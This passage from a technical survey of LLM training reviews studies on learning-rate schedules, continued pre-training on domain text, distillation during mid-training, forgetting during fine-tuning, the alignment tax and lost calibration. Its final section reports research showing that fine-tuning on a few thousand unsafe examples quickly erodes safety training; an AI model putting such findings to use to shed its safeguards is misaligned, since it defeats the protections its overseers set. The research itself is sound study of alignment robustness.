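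*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared a constant pre-training learning rate with six common schedules that lower it, in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. Every model then went through SFT on the Tülu 3 data, with the SFT learning rate chosen separately for each. The table gives the difference in average test score between the constant rate and the best of the other schedules.

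| Model and pre-training | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

Models pre-trained with a constant learning rate scored worse in every comparison before SFT but better in every one after it. Any single gap is small enough to be noise, but six wins over the best of several other schedules probably aren't. The models with a decayed rate were also two to three times as sharp. Across the 1-billion-parameter models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after SFT, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from only a handful of schedules. These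 experiments show a drawback of lowering the learning rate, but they don't compare short with long pre-training, so they don't show that longer pre-training does harm.

They also seem to conflict with EvoLM, which found that a model with a completed learning-rate schedule did much better after SFT than a copy saved partway through a longer run. One possible reason is that EvoLM used the same SFT settings for both models, whereas the experiments on constant rates tuned SFT for each model. If flatter models do best with a higher learning rate in fine-tuning than sharper ones, shared settings could favour either. The tests also differed, since the EvoLM comparison used maths problems and the constant-rate experiments used a mixture of instruction following, truthfulness and general knowledge.

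Watts and colleagues caution that sharpness can also depend on how the weights are written down. In the linear network, for example, multiplying the first matrix by ten and dividing the second by ten leaves their product unchanged, so the network gives the same answers. But the noise in the second matrix is now multiplied by numbers ten times as large. For the feature of strength 1.0, this raises the loss added by noise from 0.5 to about 25. Sharpness is therefore safest to compare between models with the same design and similar training, which is how all of these studies used it.

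### How far the effect reaches

With the same fine-tuning and tests, Springer and colleagues found no decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters, up to 3 trillion tokens. This could mean that larger models don't have the problem, or that 3 trillion tokens was too few to cause it. Three trillion tokens is about 430 per parameter for the larger model, while the smaller one began to decline at about 2,500 per parameter. The experiments don't establish that this ratio determines when decline begins, but if it does, a 7-billion-parameter model would begin to decline at roughly 17 trillion tokens.

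The results of Watts and colleagues suggest that size alone doesn't remove the fragility. At a fixed 800 tokens per parameter, the advantage of SAM over AdamW was larger in their models of 60 and 150 million parameters than in their model of 20 million. But all of these models are far smaller than any in common use. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter, so developers already train at ratios where trouble might begin.

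None of this work covers preference training or reinforcement learning. Longer pre-training helped the models trained on game records, mentioned earlier, and the benefit lasted through RL. But those runs were short and the later training closely resembled the pre-training data, conditions under which the linear network analysis would predict the least harm.

Some older evidence suggests instead that more pre-training can make the final model better. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text to fill in a missing token rather than predict the next one. They generated the text from sources they controlled, including a random grammar and an existing language model limited to its 2,000 most common tokens, so they could calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. Their models kept getting better at later tasks after reaching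 that loss. Larger models also did better on those tasks than smaller ones with the same loss.

Liu and colleagues found that among models with equal pre-training loss, the flatter ones did better on later tasks. They also proved that, in a simplified setting, once a model has reached the minimum loss, random variation between batches of training data slowly pushes it towards flatter regions. They agree with Watts and colleagues that flatness helps, but disagree about whether longer training makes a model flatter or sharper.

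Springer and colleagues reply that pre-training on web text rarely converges, so results from after convergence don't contradict theirs. That seems right but incomplete. A model that is still learning weak new features differs from one that has learned everything in its data and is only moving between equally good solutions. But the two groups also measured different things. Liu and colleagues tested how well a model learned a new task, but didn't test how much of its old ability survived. In the image experiment by Springer and colleagues, too, the new skill kept improving with more pre-training while the old ones declined.

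## What does continued training on domain text add?

After pre-training on general text, a model can be trained further on text mostly from one field. In *Don't Stop Pretraining* (2020), Gururangan and colleagues tested whether this helps. They trained RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, on two kinds of extra text. *Domain text* is a large collection from the task's field. *Task text* is the task's own training examples with the labels removed. For judging whether a film review is positive, the domain text was about two billion tokens of Amazon product reviews, and the task text was the film reviews themselves.

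"Don't Stop Pretraining" (2020) compares further pre-training of RoBERTa on text from a task's domain with further pre-training on the task's own text. Both helped on most of the paper's eight classification tasks, which came from biomedicine, computer science, news and reviews. Domain text helped most in fields far from RoBERTa's original training data, and domain text followed by task text usually gave the best scores. Training on task text took far less computation because there is so little of it, but developers have to repeat the training for each new task.

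Developers now often mix domain text with task text. EvoLM's continued pre-training used web pages about maths, which are domain text. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture also contained maths problems and question-and-answer data, which are much closer to task text. That may partly explain why so few tokens raised Olmo 3's maths scores so much.

### What fine-tuning leaves out

SFT usually computes the loss on the answers alone. Continued pre-training computes it on whole documents, so the model also learns to predict definitions, problem statements and explanations.

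The amounts of data differ even more. If EvoLM's 100,000 SFT examples averaged 1,000 tokens each, a high estimate for school maths, they would total 100 million tokens, or 1/500 of the 50 billion in its continued pre-training.

In the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li, varied wording during pre-training made facts usable that fine-tuning alone could not bring out, which suggests that documents can supply what question-and-answer pairs cannot. Billions of tokens about maths state the same ideas in very many ways, and 100,000 worked answers don't. (Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording from the start of pre-training, so their result doesn't prove that varied text works as well when it comes later.)

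The amount of data may matter more than its format, since Hassid and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning on 100 billion tokens worked much like pre-training on a narrow subject.

### Maths text in EvoLM

Qi and colleagues took their 1-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens of general pre-training. They continued pre-training copies of it in different ways on maths pages from the FineMath collection, then put every copy through the same SFT. The table shows how often each copy's single most likely answer was right on GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of the GSM8K grade-school problems.

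| Continued pre-training | Share of general text | Accuracy after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.04% |
| 50 billion tokens of maths | 0% | 19.27% |
| 48.4 billion maths, 1.6 billion general | 3.2% | 16.21% |
| 42 billion maths, 8 billion general | 16% | 21.01% |
| 34 billion maths, 16 billion general | 32% | 15.22% |

With SFT alone, the model solved about 6% of easy problems. With continued pre-training and the same SFT, it solved roughly 14% to 20%. Quadrupling general pre-training from 80 billion to 320 billion tokens had added only about two points on maths.

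The general text in the table is *replay*, meaning documents from the original pre-training data that the researchers mix in with the new ones. When a model trains only on maths, the loss doesn't penalise changes that make it worse at predicting ordinary prose. Replay adds that penalty back. In EvoLM, scores on commonsense and school science fell as the maths budget grew, but at every budget they were higher with 8 billion tokens of replay than without it.

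The case that replay also helps with the maths is weaker. Qi and colleagues recommend a replay share of about 5%, but their best mixture had 16%, and the mixture closest to 5%, with 3.2%, did worse than no replay. As the share of general text rises, accuracy goes down, up and down again, which a simple trade-off would not produce. Differences of a few points between these runs are probably noise, including the 1.7 points by which the best mixture beat pure maths. The gap of at least nine points between any of these runs and no continued pre-training is too large to be noise.

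Qi and colleagues also kept the replay at 8 billion tokens and varied the amount of maths text. The average score on the two maths tests rose from about 5% with 2 billion tokens of maths to 12% with 32 billion, then stayed level up to 42 billion. Scores on out-of-domain tasks followed a similar curve. The small model had probably reached its limit, since the 4-billion-parameter model scored much higher after the same training.

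The benefit of continued pre-training was clearest in reinforcement learning. Without it, the model after RL did worse than the model after SFT alone on three measures: a majority vote over 16 answers, the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and pass@16. With continued pre-training on maths text, RL helped, and it helped more as the amount of text grew. Qi and colleagues did not test why, but a plausible reason is that a model that can barely do the task gives RL few correct answers to strengthen, and many of those will have reached the right number through flawed reasoning. Strengthening them makes the model's answers more alike without making them better, and all three measures depend on having varied answers.

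### Does the gain survive later training?

Developers rarely release a model straight after continued training on domain text, so a gain from it is useful only if it lasts through post-training. Several studies from 2026 tested whether such gains last, using models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters.

**Biology.** Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* that even a very small amount of continued training on biology text helped. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass over 200,000 web documents about biology, each cut off at 1,024 tokens. That is at most 205 million tokens, less than half a percent of what EvoLM used. They then attached a frozen network that reads DNA or gene activity, and trained the models with SFT and RL on two tasks. One task was to name the disease that a mutation leads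 to, given the molecular pathway the mutation disturbs. The other was to choose the best drug target from five genes. The out-of-domain tests used pathways and a disease that the models had not seen in training.

Models given continued training on domain text did better at almost every stage, particularly the smaller model and on out-of-domain tests. Fesser and colleagues conclude that without it, later training has to teach the language of biology, the form of the task and the reasoning all at once. They report that the gains were largest after RL, but for the smaller model on unseen pathways they give gains of 0.2 after SFT and 0.08 after RL. The 0.2 is hard to believe, because the same model without the continued training scored 0.725 on unseen pathways after SFT, and adding 0.2 would put it above its own score of 0.893 on familiar ones. If 0.2 is a misprint for 0.02, the numbers agree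 with the claim.

**News.** Continued pre-training can also update models that have gone out of date. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended. They tested the models on true-or-false and multiple-choice questions drawn from daily news. They then gave the original and updated versions of two of the models the same SFT and preference training. The table gives average accuracy on the news questions, in percent.

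| Model | Before post-training | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, original | 55 | 48 | 48 |
| OLMo 2 7B, updated | 60 | 53 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 60 | 51 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, updated at a low learning rate | 61 | 52 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, updated at a higher learning rate | 62 | 54 | 54 |

Post-training lowered the scores of every model. For OLMo it lowered the updated and original versions by about the same amount, so the five-point gain from the update remained. For Llama the gain was small to begin with, and after preference training the updated versions scored between two points below and one point above the original. Öncel and colleagues describe preference training as slightly hurting the updated Llama, but the accuracy of the updated versions hardly changed, and the original caught up by gaining two points. Differences this small could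 well be noise, since retraining two of the smaller models changed their results by up to 1.5 points.

After the updates, average scores on thirteen general tests stayed within one point of the original for all six models, and five of the six improved on news from before their cutoff. The likely explanation is replay, or training again on earlier data, although the researchers added none on purpose. Web crawls return to the same pages, and only 30–40% of the addresses in the new data had never appeared in an earlier crawl.

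The models also forgot a lot, which the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about older news, the update to OLMo 2 7B turned 26.0% of the answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. Across 191 combinations of model and settings, models that learned more also forgot more, losing roughly 0.6 answers for each extra one gained. No setting produced a lot of learning with almost no forgetting.

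**Code.** Coding agents are models that work through a software problem in steps, running commands and reading the output. In *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (2026), Wang, Liang and colleagues added a stage before agent training in which they removed a function from a Python file and trained the model to write it back from the surrounding code. They reasoned that a function call resembles an agent's step, because in both cases a request returns a result computed elsewhere, and what follows has to build on that result. The training set had about 400,000 of these exercises, totaling 2.6 billion tokens, from 968 code repositories.

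On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 15.0% to 17.8% with one standard set of agent training data and from 12.3% to 17.6% with another. A 14-billion-parameter model rose from 26.2% to 29.2%, and an 8-billion-parameter model from a newer family rose from 31.8% to 35.0%. Wang and colleagues reproduced the baselines for these comparisons themselves. The developers of the first set of agent training data had reported a baseline of 19.0%, which is higher than the 17.8% reached with the extra stage. The 14-billion-parameter model's published baseline is 26.8%, which reduces its gain from 3.0 to 2.4 points.

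The pattern of the gains is more convincing than their size. Exercises about how functions in a file depend on each other should help most with issues whose fix changes several functions in one file. On the 88 issues of this kind, the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 13.6% to 22.7%, while on the 341 single-function issues it gained 2.1 points. The infilling stage also preserved most of the model's earlier programming ability. Agent training alone cut its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of ordinary programming problems, from 37.2% to 24.1%, but with the infilling stage first, the score after agent training was 35.2%.

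However, this stage is only partly continued pre-training. It uses ordinary code, but the loss is computed only on the missing piece, as in SFT, and Gemini-3-Flash, another company's model, wrote the reasoning and code that the trained model learned to produce. In a smaller experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues left out the reasoning and kept about half of the gain. So part of the benefit comes from the structure of the code and part from a stronger model's explanations.

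**Timing.** In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) varied when the model first saw the domain data, which none of the studies above did. They pre-trained models of 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, trained them on a small target dataset such as text about music, and then fine-tuned them on something unrelated, such as chemistry. In some runs, they also mixed part of the target dataset into the pre-training data. They measured loss because models this small score near chance on most tests.

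When every model trained on the music text until it stopped improving, early exposure made almost no difference to the music loss at that point. After the chemistry stage, the more music text a model had seen during pre-training, the less it had forgotten. Models with early exposure had read more music text in total, so Feng and colleagues also ran a version in which each model saw every music token exactly once, either during pre-training or afterwards. Moving tokens earlier raised the music loss right after the music stage but lowered it after the chemistry stage. Feng and colleagues conclude that splitting the data between pre-training and the music stage works best, and they found that early exposure also helped in models with 1 billion parameters.

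Two models can therefore perform equally well after continued training on domain text but differ after further training. Later training can also erase a large early lead.

### When the lead fades

The clearest example comes from *distillation*, in which a model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a finished model (the teacher) gives to every possible next token, either besides or instead of predicting the real one. These probabilities give the student more information from the same text.

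Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ReMiT*, used distillation as a baseline for their own method. They gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model 50 billion tokens of mid-training, either with the ordinary loss or by distillation from the released RL-trained version of the same model, then ran the same post-training on both models. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, ran a similar experiment with 60 billion tokens, a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a loss that weighted the teacher and the real text equally. The table shows distillation's lead over ordinary mid-training, in points.

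| Experiment | After mid-training | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B, ten mixed tests | +7.4 | +3.1 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Huang and colleagues, Youtu-LLM-2B, ten mixed tests | +1.9 | +1.6 | +1.5 | – |
| He and colleagues, OLMo 2 1B, six reasoning tests | +10.0 | – | – | +7.3 |

Huang and colleagues changed some of their tests after mid-training, so part of the drop in their OLMo result may come from that change. They attribute the drop to over-alignment, meaning that the student copied its teacher so closely that it had little room left to adapt. The individual scores suggest that the distilled model's lead also shrank because SFT taught the other model skills that the distilled model already had. Right after mid-training, the distilled OLMo model was 29 points ahead on IFEval, the test of instruction following, which accounted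 for about 40% of its average lead. After SFT had taught the other model to follow instructions too, the distilled model was 1.2 points ahead on IFEval.

That can't explain the maths scores. On GSM8K, the distilled model of Huang and colleagues went from 13 points ahead of the model with ordinary mid-training to 4 points behind it after RL, while that of He and colleagues went from 17 points ahead to 9 ahead. The two models with ordinary mid-training ended up almost level, at 66.7% and 67.0%, so the post-training was probably comparable. The two studies used teachers of different sizes and put different weights on the real text. But He and colleagues also tried a 1-billion-parameter teacher and several weights, and report that the reasoning gains lasted, so neither difference clearly explains the results. With only one experiment each way, I would not say whether the gains from distillation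 generally last.

Both groups found methods that held up better than plain distillation. Huang and colleagues keep the real next token as the target and use the RL-trained model only to decide how much each token counts. If $\Delta_t$ is how much higher the RL-trained model's log-probability for the real token is than the student's, and $\bar\Delta$ is the average of that over the passage, the weight is

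$$w_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-(\Delta_t-\bar\Delta)}},\; 0.8,\; 1.2\right)$$

A token with an average gap gets a weight of 1. One with a gap 0.2 above average gets about 1.1, and one with a gap 1.0 above average would get 1.46, which the limits reduce to 1.2. The tokens with the largest gaps are often words that direct an argument, such as "Therefore" and "So". On OLMo, this weighting gave a lead of 5.2 points after mid-training, which was smaller than distillation's, and a lead of 3.4 points after RL, which was larger than distillation's.

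He and colleagues investigated why distillation during mid-training improved reasoning but made the student slightly worse at recalling facts, although the same method had improved both when used from the beginning of pre-training. They argue that a teacher predicts the next token much more confidently in maths than in general prose, and that by the start of mid-training the student has already learned most of the facts the teacher predicts confidently. When they ranked facts by the teacher's confidence, the student recalled 67% of the top fifth and 5% of the bottom fifth. On the facts still to be learned, the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, so distillation pushes the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as the ordinary loss does.

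They therefore use the teacher only on the 20% of tokens where it is most certain, and use the ordinary loss on the rest. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, average reasoning accuracy was 44.7% after mid-training, compared with 26.1% with the ordinary loss, and 50.6% after all of post-training, compared with 38.5%. Factual recall was one point lower than with the ordinary loss after mid-training but 0.7 points higher at the end, because the model trained with the ordinary loss forgot more during post-training.

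### When this stage closes the gap

Continued pre-training helps most when the base model hasn't learned the domain and the later training data are too few to teach it. EvoLM is close to this ideal case, with a small model pre-trained on general web text and only 100,000 maths examples for later training. Continued pre-training adds less when the model has already been trained on a lot of text. In the news experiments, models with more pre-training tokens per parameter tended to gain less (a rank correlation of −0.63). OLMo 2 7B, with about 600 tokens per parameter, gained the most, and Llama 3.2 1B, with up to 9,000, lost a little. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just six models and they also differed in data and design, but it fits the finding of Springer and colleagues that long pre-training makes a model harder to change later.

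The new text also has to be good, and beyond some point adding more of it doesn't help. Öncel and colleagues compared 6 billion tokens of strictly filtered pages with 40 billion tokens of loosely filtered ones, and the larger set helped only one of the three models they tested, by about two points. The amount needed depends on the goal. EvoLM's model needed about 32 billion tokens to learn maths it had hardly seen, while a few billion brought the news models most of the way up to date. Some of the old data should also stay in the mixture. A fresh web crawl already includes similar text, but a pure maths or medical collection doesn't.

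Finally, mid-training should teach what post-training won't. The later data were too small or too narrow to teach the maths knowledge in EvoLM or the links between functions in the coding study, and the gains from mid-training lasted to the end. Instruction following is different because every post-training pipeline teaches it. A developer choosing between two mid-training recipes should therefore put both through at least a short version of the later stages before comparing them.

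## What do fine-tuning and alignment training make a model lose?

Sharp minima and high learning rates make a model forget more during later training, as earlier sections described. Which abilities it loses depends partly on what that training teaches.

### Learning one task at the expense of others

Sun and Dredze fine-tuned copies of each OLMo-1B checkpoint on one dataset and tested them on the others. They separated classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few labels, from generation tasks, where the model writes a summary or a question. For checkpoint $i$ fine-tuned on dataset $t$, they calculated the mean ratio of change over the other test datasets $D_E$:

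$$\text{MRC} = \frac{1}{|D_E\setminus\{t\}|}\sum_{d\in D_E,\,d\neq t}\frac{\text{Perf}^i_t(d)-\text{Perf}^i_{\text{base}}(d)}{\text{Perf}^i_{\text{base}}(d)}$$

Suppose the base model scores 20 and 40 on two tests, and the fine-tuned copy scores 10 and 30. The changes are −50% and −25%, so the MRC is −37.5%.

Fine-tuning on classification lowered models' performance on generation tasks by 61.4%. Fine-tuning on generation changed their performance on classification by 0.3%, which is not significantly different from zero. The pattern was the same throughout pre-training. Sun and Dredze suggest that classification is a special case of generation, so a model that learns to generate can still classify, but not the other way round.

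The scoring may exaggerate the difference between generation and classification tasks. On generation tasks, the model writes up to 60 tokens and is scored on their overlap with a reference text. A model that has learned to reply with a single label would score close to zero, even if it could still write a summary after a little retraining. On classification tasks, Sun and Dredze compared only the probabilities of the possible labels. The base model already scored at about chance and had little room to fall, so the 0.3% is weak evidence that the model kept anything.

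In EvoLM, Qi and colleagues measured how the damage depends on the amount of SFT. They gave their 1-billion-parameter model continued pre-training on maths, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 maths examples for 1 to 32 epochs. Maths scores rose until about 8 epochs and then levelled off. Scores on the out-of-domain tasks peaked at 2 to 4 epochs and then fell, so a developer who looked only at maths would train for too long.

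Qi and colleagues also trained for a single epoch, so that no example was repeated, and raised the number of examples from 50,000 to 400,000. Maths scores improved steadily, but out-of-domain scores fluctuated and sometimes fell, so repeating examples isn't the only cause of the losses. In both experiments, RL added less after more SFT.

How much a model loses also depends on the answers it is trained on. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used either SFT or RL to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions with different settings and compared those that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models scored nearly as well as before on six older tests, while the SFT models lost a lot, especially after training on maths.

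Shenfeld and colleagues trace this to how far the model's answers on the new task move from its original ones, measured by KL divergence (how much two probability distributions differ). RL strengthens answers that the model already sometimes gives, while SFT can train it toward answers that it would almost never write. They tested this on a small image network that had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many sets of labels were correct. SFT caused more forgetting than RL when the correct labels were chosen arbitrarily, but less than RL when they were the ones closest to the network's own answers.

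### New facts and false answers

Facts that the base model doesn't know are an extreme case of unfamiliar answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of teaching a model such facts through SFT. They asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question with ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt, they took the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers. They called a fact unknown if none of the answers from any prompt was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

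The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If Gekhman and colleagues stopped training when the score on separate validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 epochs it had learned them all and answered more of the other questions wrongly. A linear formula fitted test accuracy well:

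$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the dataset size. When half of the examples are unknown, a model scores about 40.6% after learning only the known half and 36.4% after learning both halves.

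The average understates the worst damage. After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had reliably got right, compared with 95.6% with early stopping.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the cause. SFT might teach a model to answer whether or not it knows, new facts might use up limited storage, or they might overwrite similar old ones. The researchers taught models invented facts about places that had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena", or random codes. With realistic names, forgetting grew with the number of facts, and a model that had learned that Bergadena is in Greece made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. With random codes, the models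 forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts. This is good evidence for overwriting, since the other two explanations predict harm in both cases.

The mix of known and new facts also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on facts about invented people. When every example of one type of fact, such as university subjects, was new to the model, even a few examples did more harm than a larger number of new examples mixed with known ones. The model's attention weights, which set how strongly each earlier token affects the next, also shifted away from the person's name. Adding some known facts near the end of training partly reversed this.

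Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, updating only the model's attention layers, kept its accuracy on old facts at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT. But the model learned almost none of the new facts, so this method suits developers who want to teach a format or a style rather than facts. The second, *self-distillation*, keeps a frozen copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalises the model for giving different probabilities from the copy. The model learned the new facts about as fast as with ordinary SFT, but its accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points from its peak instead of 15.

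These experiments trained models on many new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary instructions instead, accuracy on old facts was only 2.6 points below the base model's with SFT, and 3.1 points above it with self-distillation.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call a model's loss of abilities during alignment training the *alignment tax*. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) measured it in a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model during preference training for helpful and harmless answers. As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Commonsense scores rose at first, then fell.

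Each remedy they tried reduced the forgetting but also lowered the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the model's weights before preference training, $\theta_0$, with its weights afterwards, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

$\alpha$ sets how much of the preference training to keep. Replay is another remedy. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, reports that it reduced losses without lowering people's preference for the model's answers. Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat replay on two of three tests, even when they replayed up to four times as much text as they used for preference training.

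Models can also lose *calibration*, the match between their confidence and how often they are right, which accuracy scores don't measure. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their aligned versions on 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 95%. The base models gave 38 to 104 such answers and the aligned versions 560 to 2,061, a 10- to 35-fold increase. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 points.

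Some of this comes from the chat format used with aligned models, so Huang, Li and colleagues gave three of the aligned models the same plain prompts as the base models. The table shows how many confident wrong answers the models gave in this separate experiment.

| Model | Base model | Aligned, chat format | Aligned, plain format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
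| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights cause most of the increase in confident errors, but their own counts suggest that the chat format matters at least as much. Removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral, two-thirds for Qwen3 and 85% for Llama. The weight changes also contribute, since without the format the aligned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. The researchers also changed preference training to limit how far the preferred answer's score can exceed the rejected one's. This cut confident errors by up to 35% compared with standard preference training, which is small relative to a tenfold increase.

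Part of the problem may be what developers reward. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that admits when it doesn't know.

Alignment training also makes a model's answers more alike. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reviews evidence of this across many model families and reports that raising the sampling temperature doesn't restore the variety. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that base models predict people's behaviour better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. Across generations of Qwen models, the base models became better at this but their instruction-tuned versions fell further behind, so post-training removed part of the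 gain from better pre-training.

Fine-tuning and alignment training do not weaken every ability. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) finds that reasoning models outperform their base models at recalling facts when the recall takes several organised steps. Teaching alignment earlier does not eliminate the losses. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models that saw alignment material during pre-training scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general tests.

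### Skills from post-training go first

Developers often need to update a finished model with new documents, and repeating all of its post-training is expensive. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied what a model loses in such an update. They took four post-trained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained them on either 5,000 invented news stories or about 3,200 biomedical documents. They ran seven general tests before and after the update.

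The update hurt instruction following, maths and code most. These were also the only skills that post-training had clearly improved in all four models. Padmanabhan and colleagues report an overall correlation of about 0.9 between how much each test score gained in post-training and how much it lost in the update. The correlation was 0.83, 0.94 and 0.98 in three of the models, but only 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B.

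Post-training had made that model much worse on two tests. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, its score fell from 56.5 to 47.4 in post-training, then rose to 53.9 after the update on news stories, which had nothing to do with puzzles. The model apparently still had the ability, and the update made it usable again. But on MMLU-Pro, its score fell from 47.4 to 34.7 in post-training, and the same update lowered it further, to 26.9. The update therefore did not simply return the model to its base state, which would have raised both scores.

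Their remedy is a form of context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had just read a text. Suppose a news story begins by reporting that a company has moved to Lisbon, and a later sentence mentions its Lisbon office. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the story up to that sentence and gives probabilities for each token in the sentence. The model in training, the student, sees only that sentence and learns to match the teacher's probabilities. To predict "Lisbon" as confidently as the teacher, the student has to store in its weights the fact that the company moved there. Where the earlier sentences don't affect the teacher's predictions, the student's predictions already match and the student hardly changes.

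The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B after the update on news stories. Ordinary fine-tuning appears twice, once with the learning rate at which the model learned the most news and once with a rate chosen to limit forgetting.

| Model | News questions | Instruction following | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 57.2 | 27.4 | 56.1 |
| After post-training | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
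| Ordinary update, most news learned | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Ordinary update, limited forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| Context distillation, limited forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The first ordinary update erased all the gain in maths from post-training. Changing the learning rate preserved most of the skills that were otherwise lost, and lowered the score on the news questions by less than five points. The main advantage of context distillation is therefore that the model learns more for the same amount of forgetting. This held for all four models and both sets of documents.

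Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that KL divergence predicts forgetting. Larger divergence was associated with more forgetting for the news stories, but the relationship was often reversed for the biomedical documents. Each correlation is based on only six models, so these results cast doubt on the finding but don't refute it.

### Why behaviour drifts back

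Skills learned in post-training may be fragile because they come from so little data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* by treating a language model as a compression program, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did when they measured program lengths. A model of limited size must divide its capacity between the huge pre-training dataset and the small alignment dataset. If training on a third dataset then disturbs the model, it keeps the total number of bits lowest by preserving its compression of the larger dataset.

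Ji and colleagues' theorem states that the fit to each dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If $|\mathcal{D}_i|$ is the size of dataset $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is how far the model's predictions move away from it, then $|\mathcal{D}_i| \cdot \Delta_i$ is about the same for every dataset. If there is 10,000 times as much pre-training text as alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training text. Ji and colleagues compare this to stiff and soft springs joined end to end, where a pull stretches the soft one more.

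The theorem assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the text, which Ji and colleagues call its main limitation. The conclusion therefore depends more on the experiments than on the theorem.

In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved copies of three Llama models at successive points in supervised fine-tuning and collected answers from each copy. Training a later copy on an earlier copy's answers gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy on the later one's answers. This held in all 27 comparisons, though some of the gaps were tiny. They conclude that undoing alignment is easier than adding it.

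In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer but lost that safety faster, and ended up less safe. Safety also dropped more steeply at first in larger models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in copies of TinyLlama with more pre-training. The TinyLlama result agrees with Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pre-training makes later changes more damaging, but it comes from only three copies from one run.

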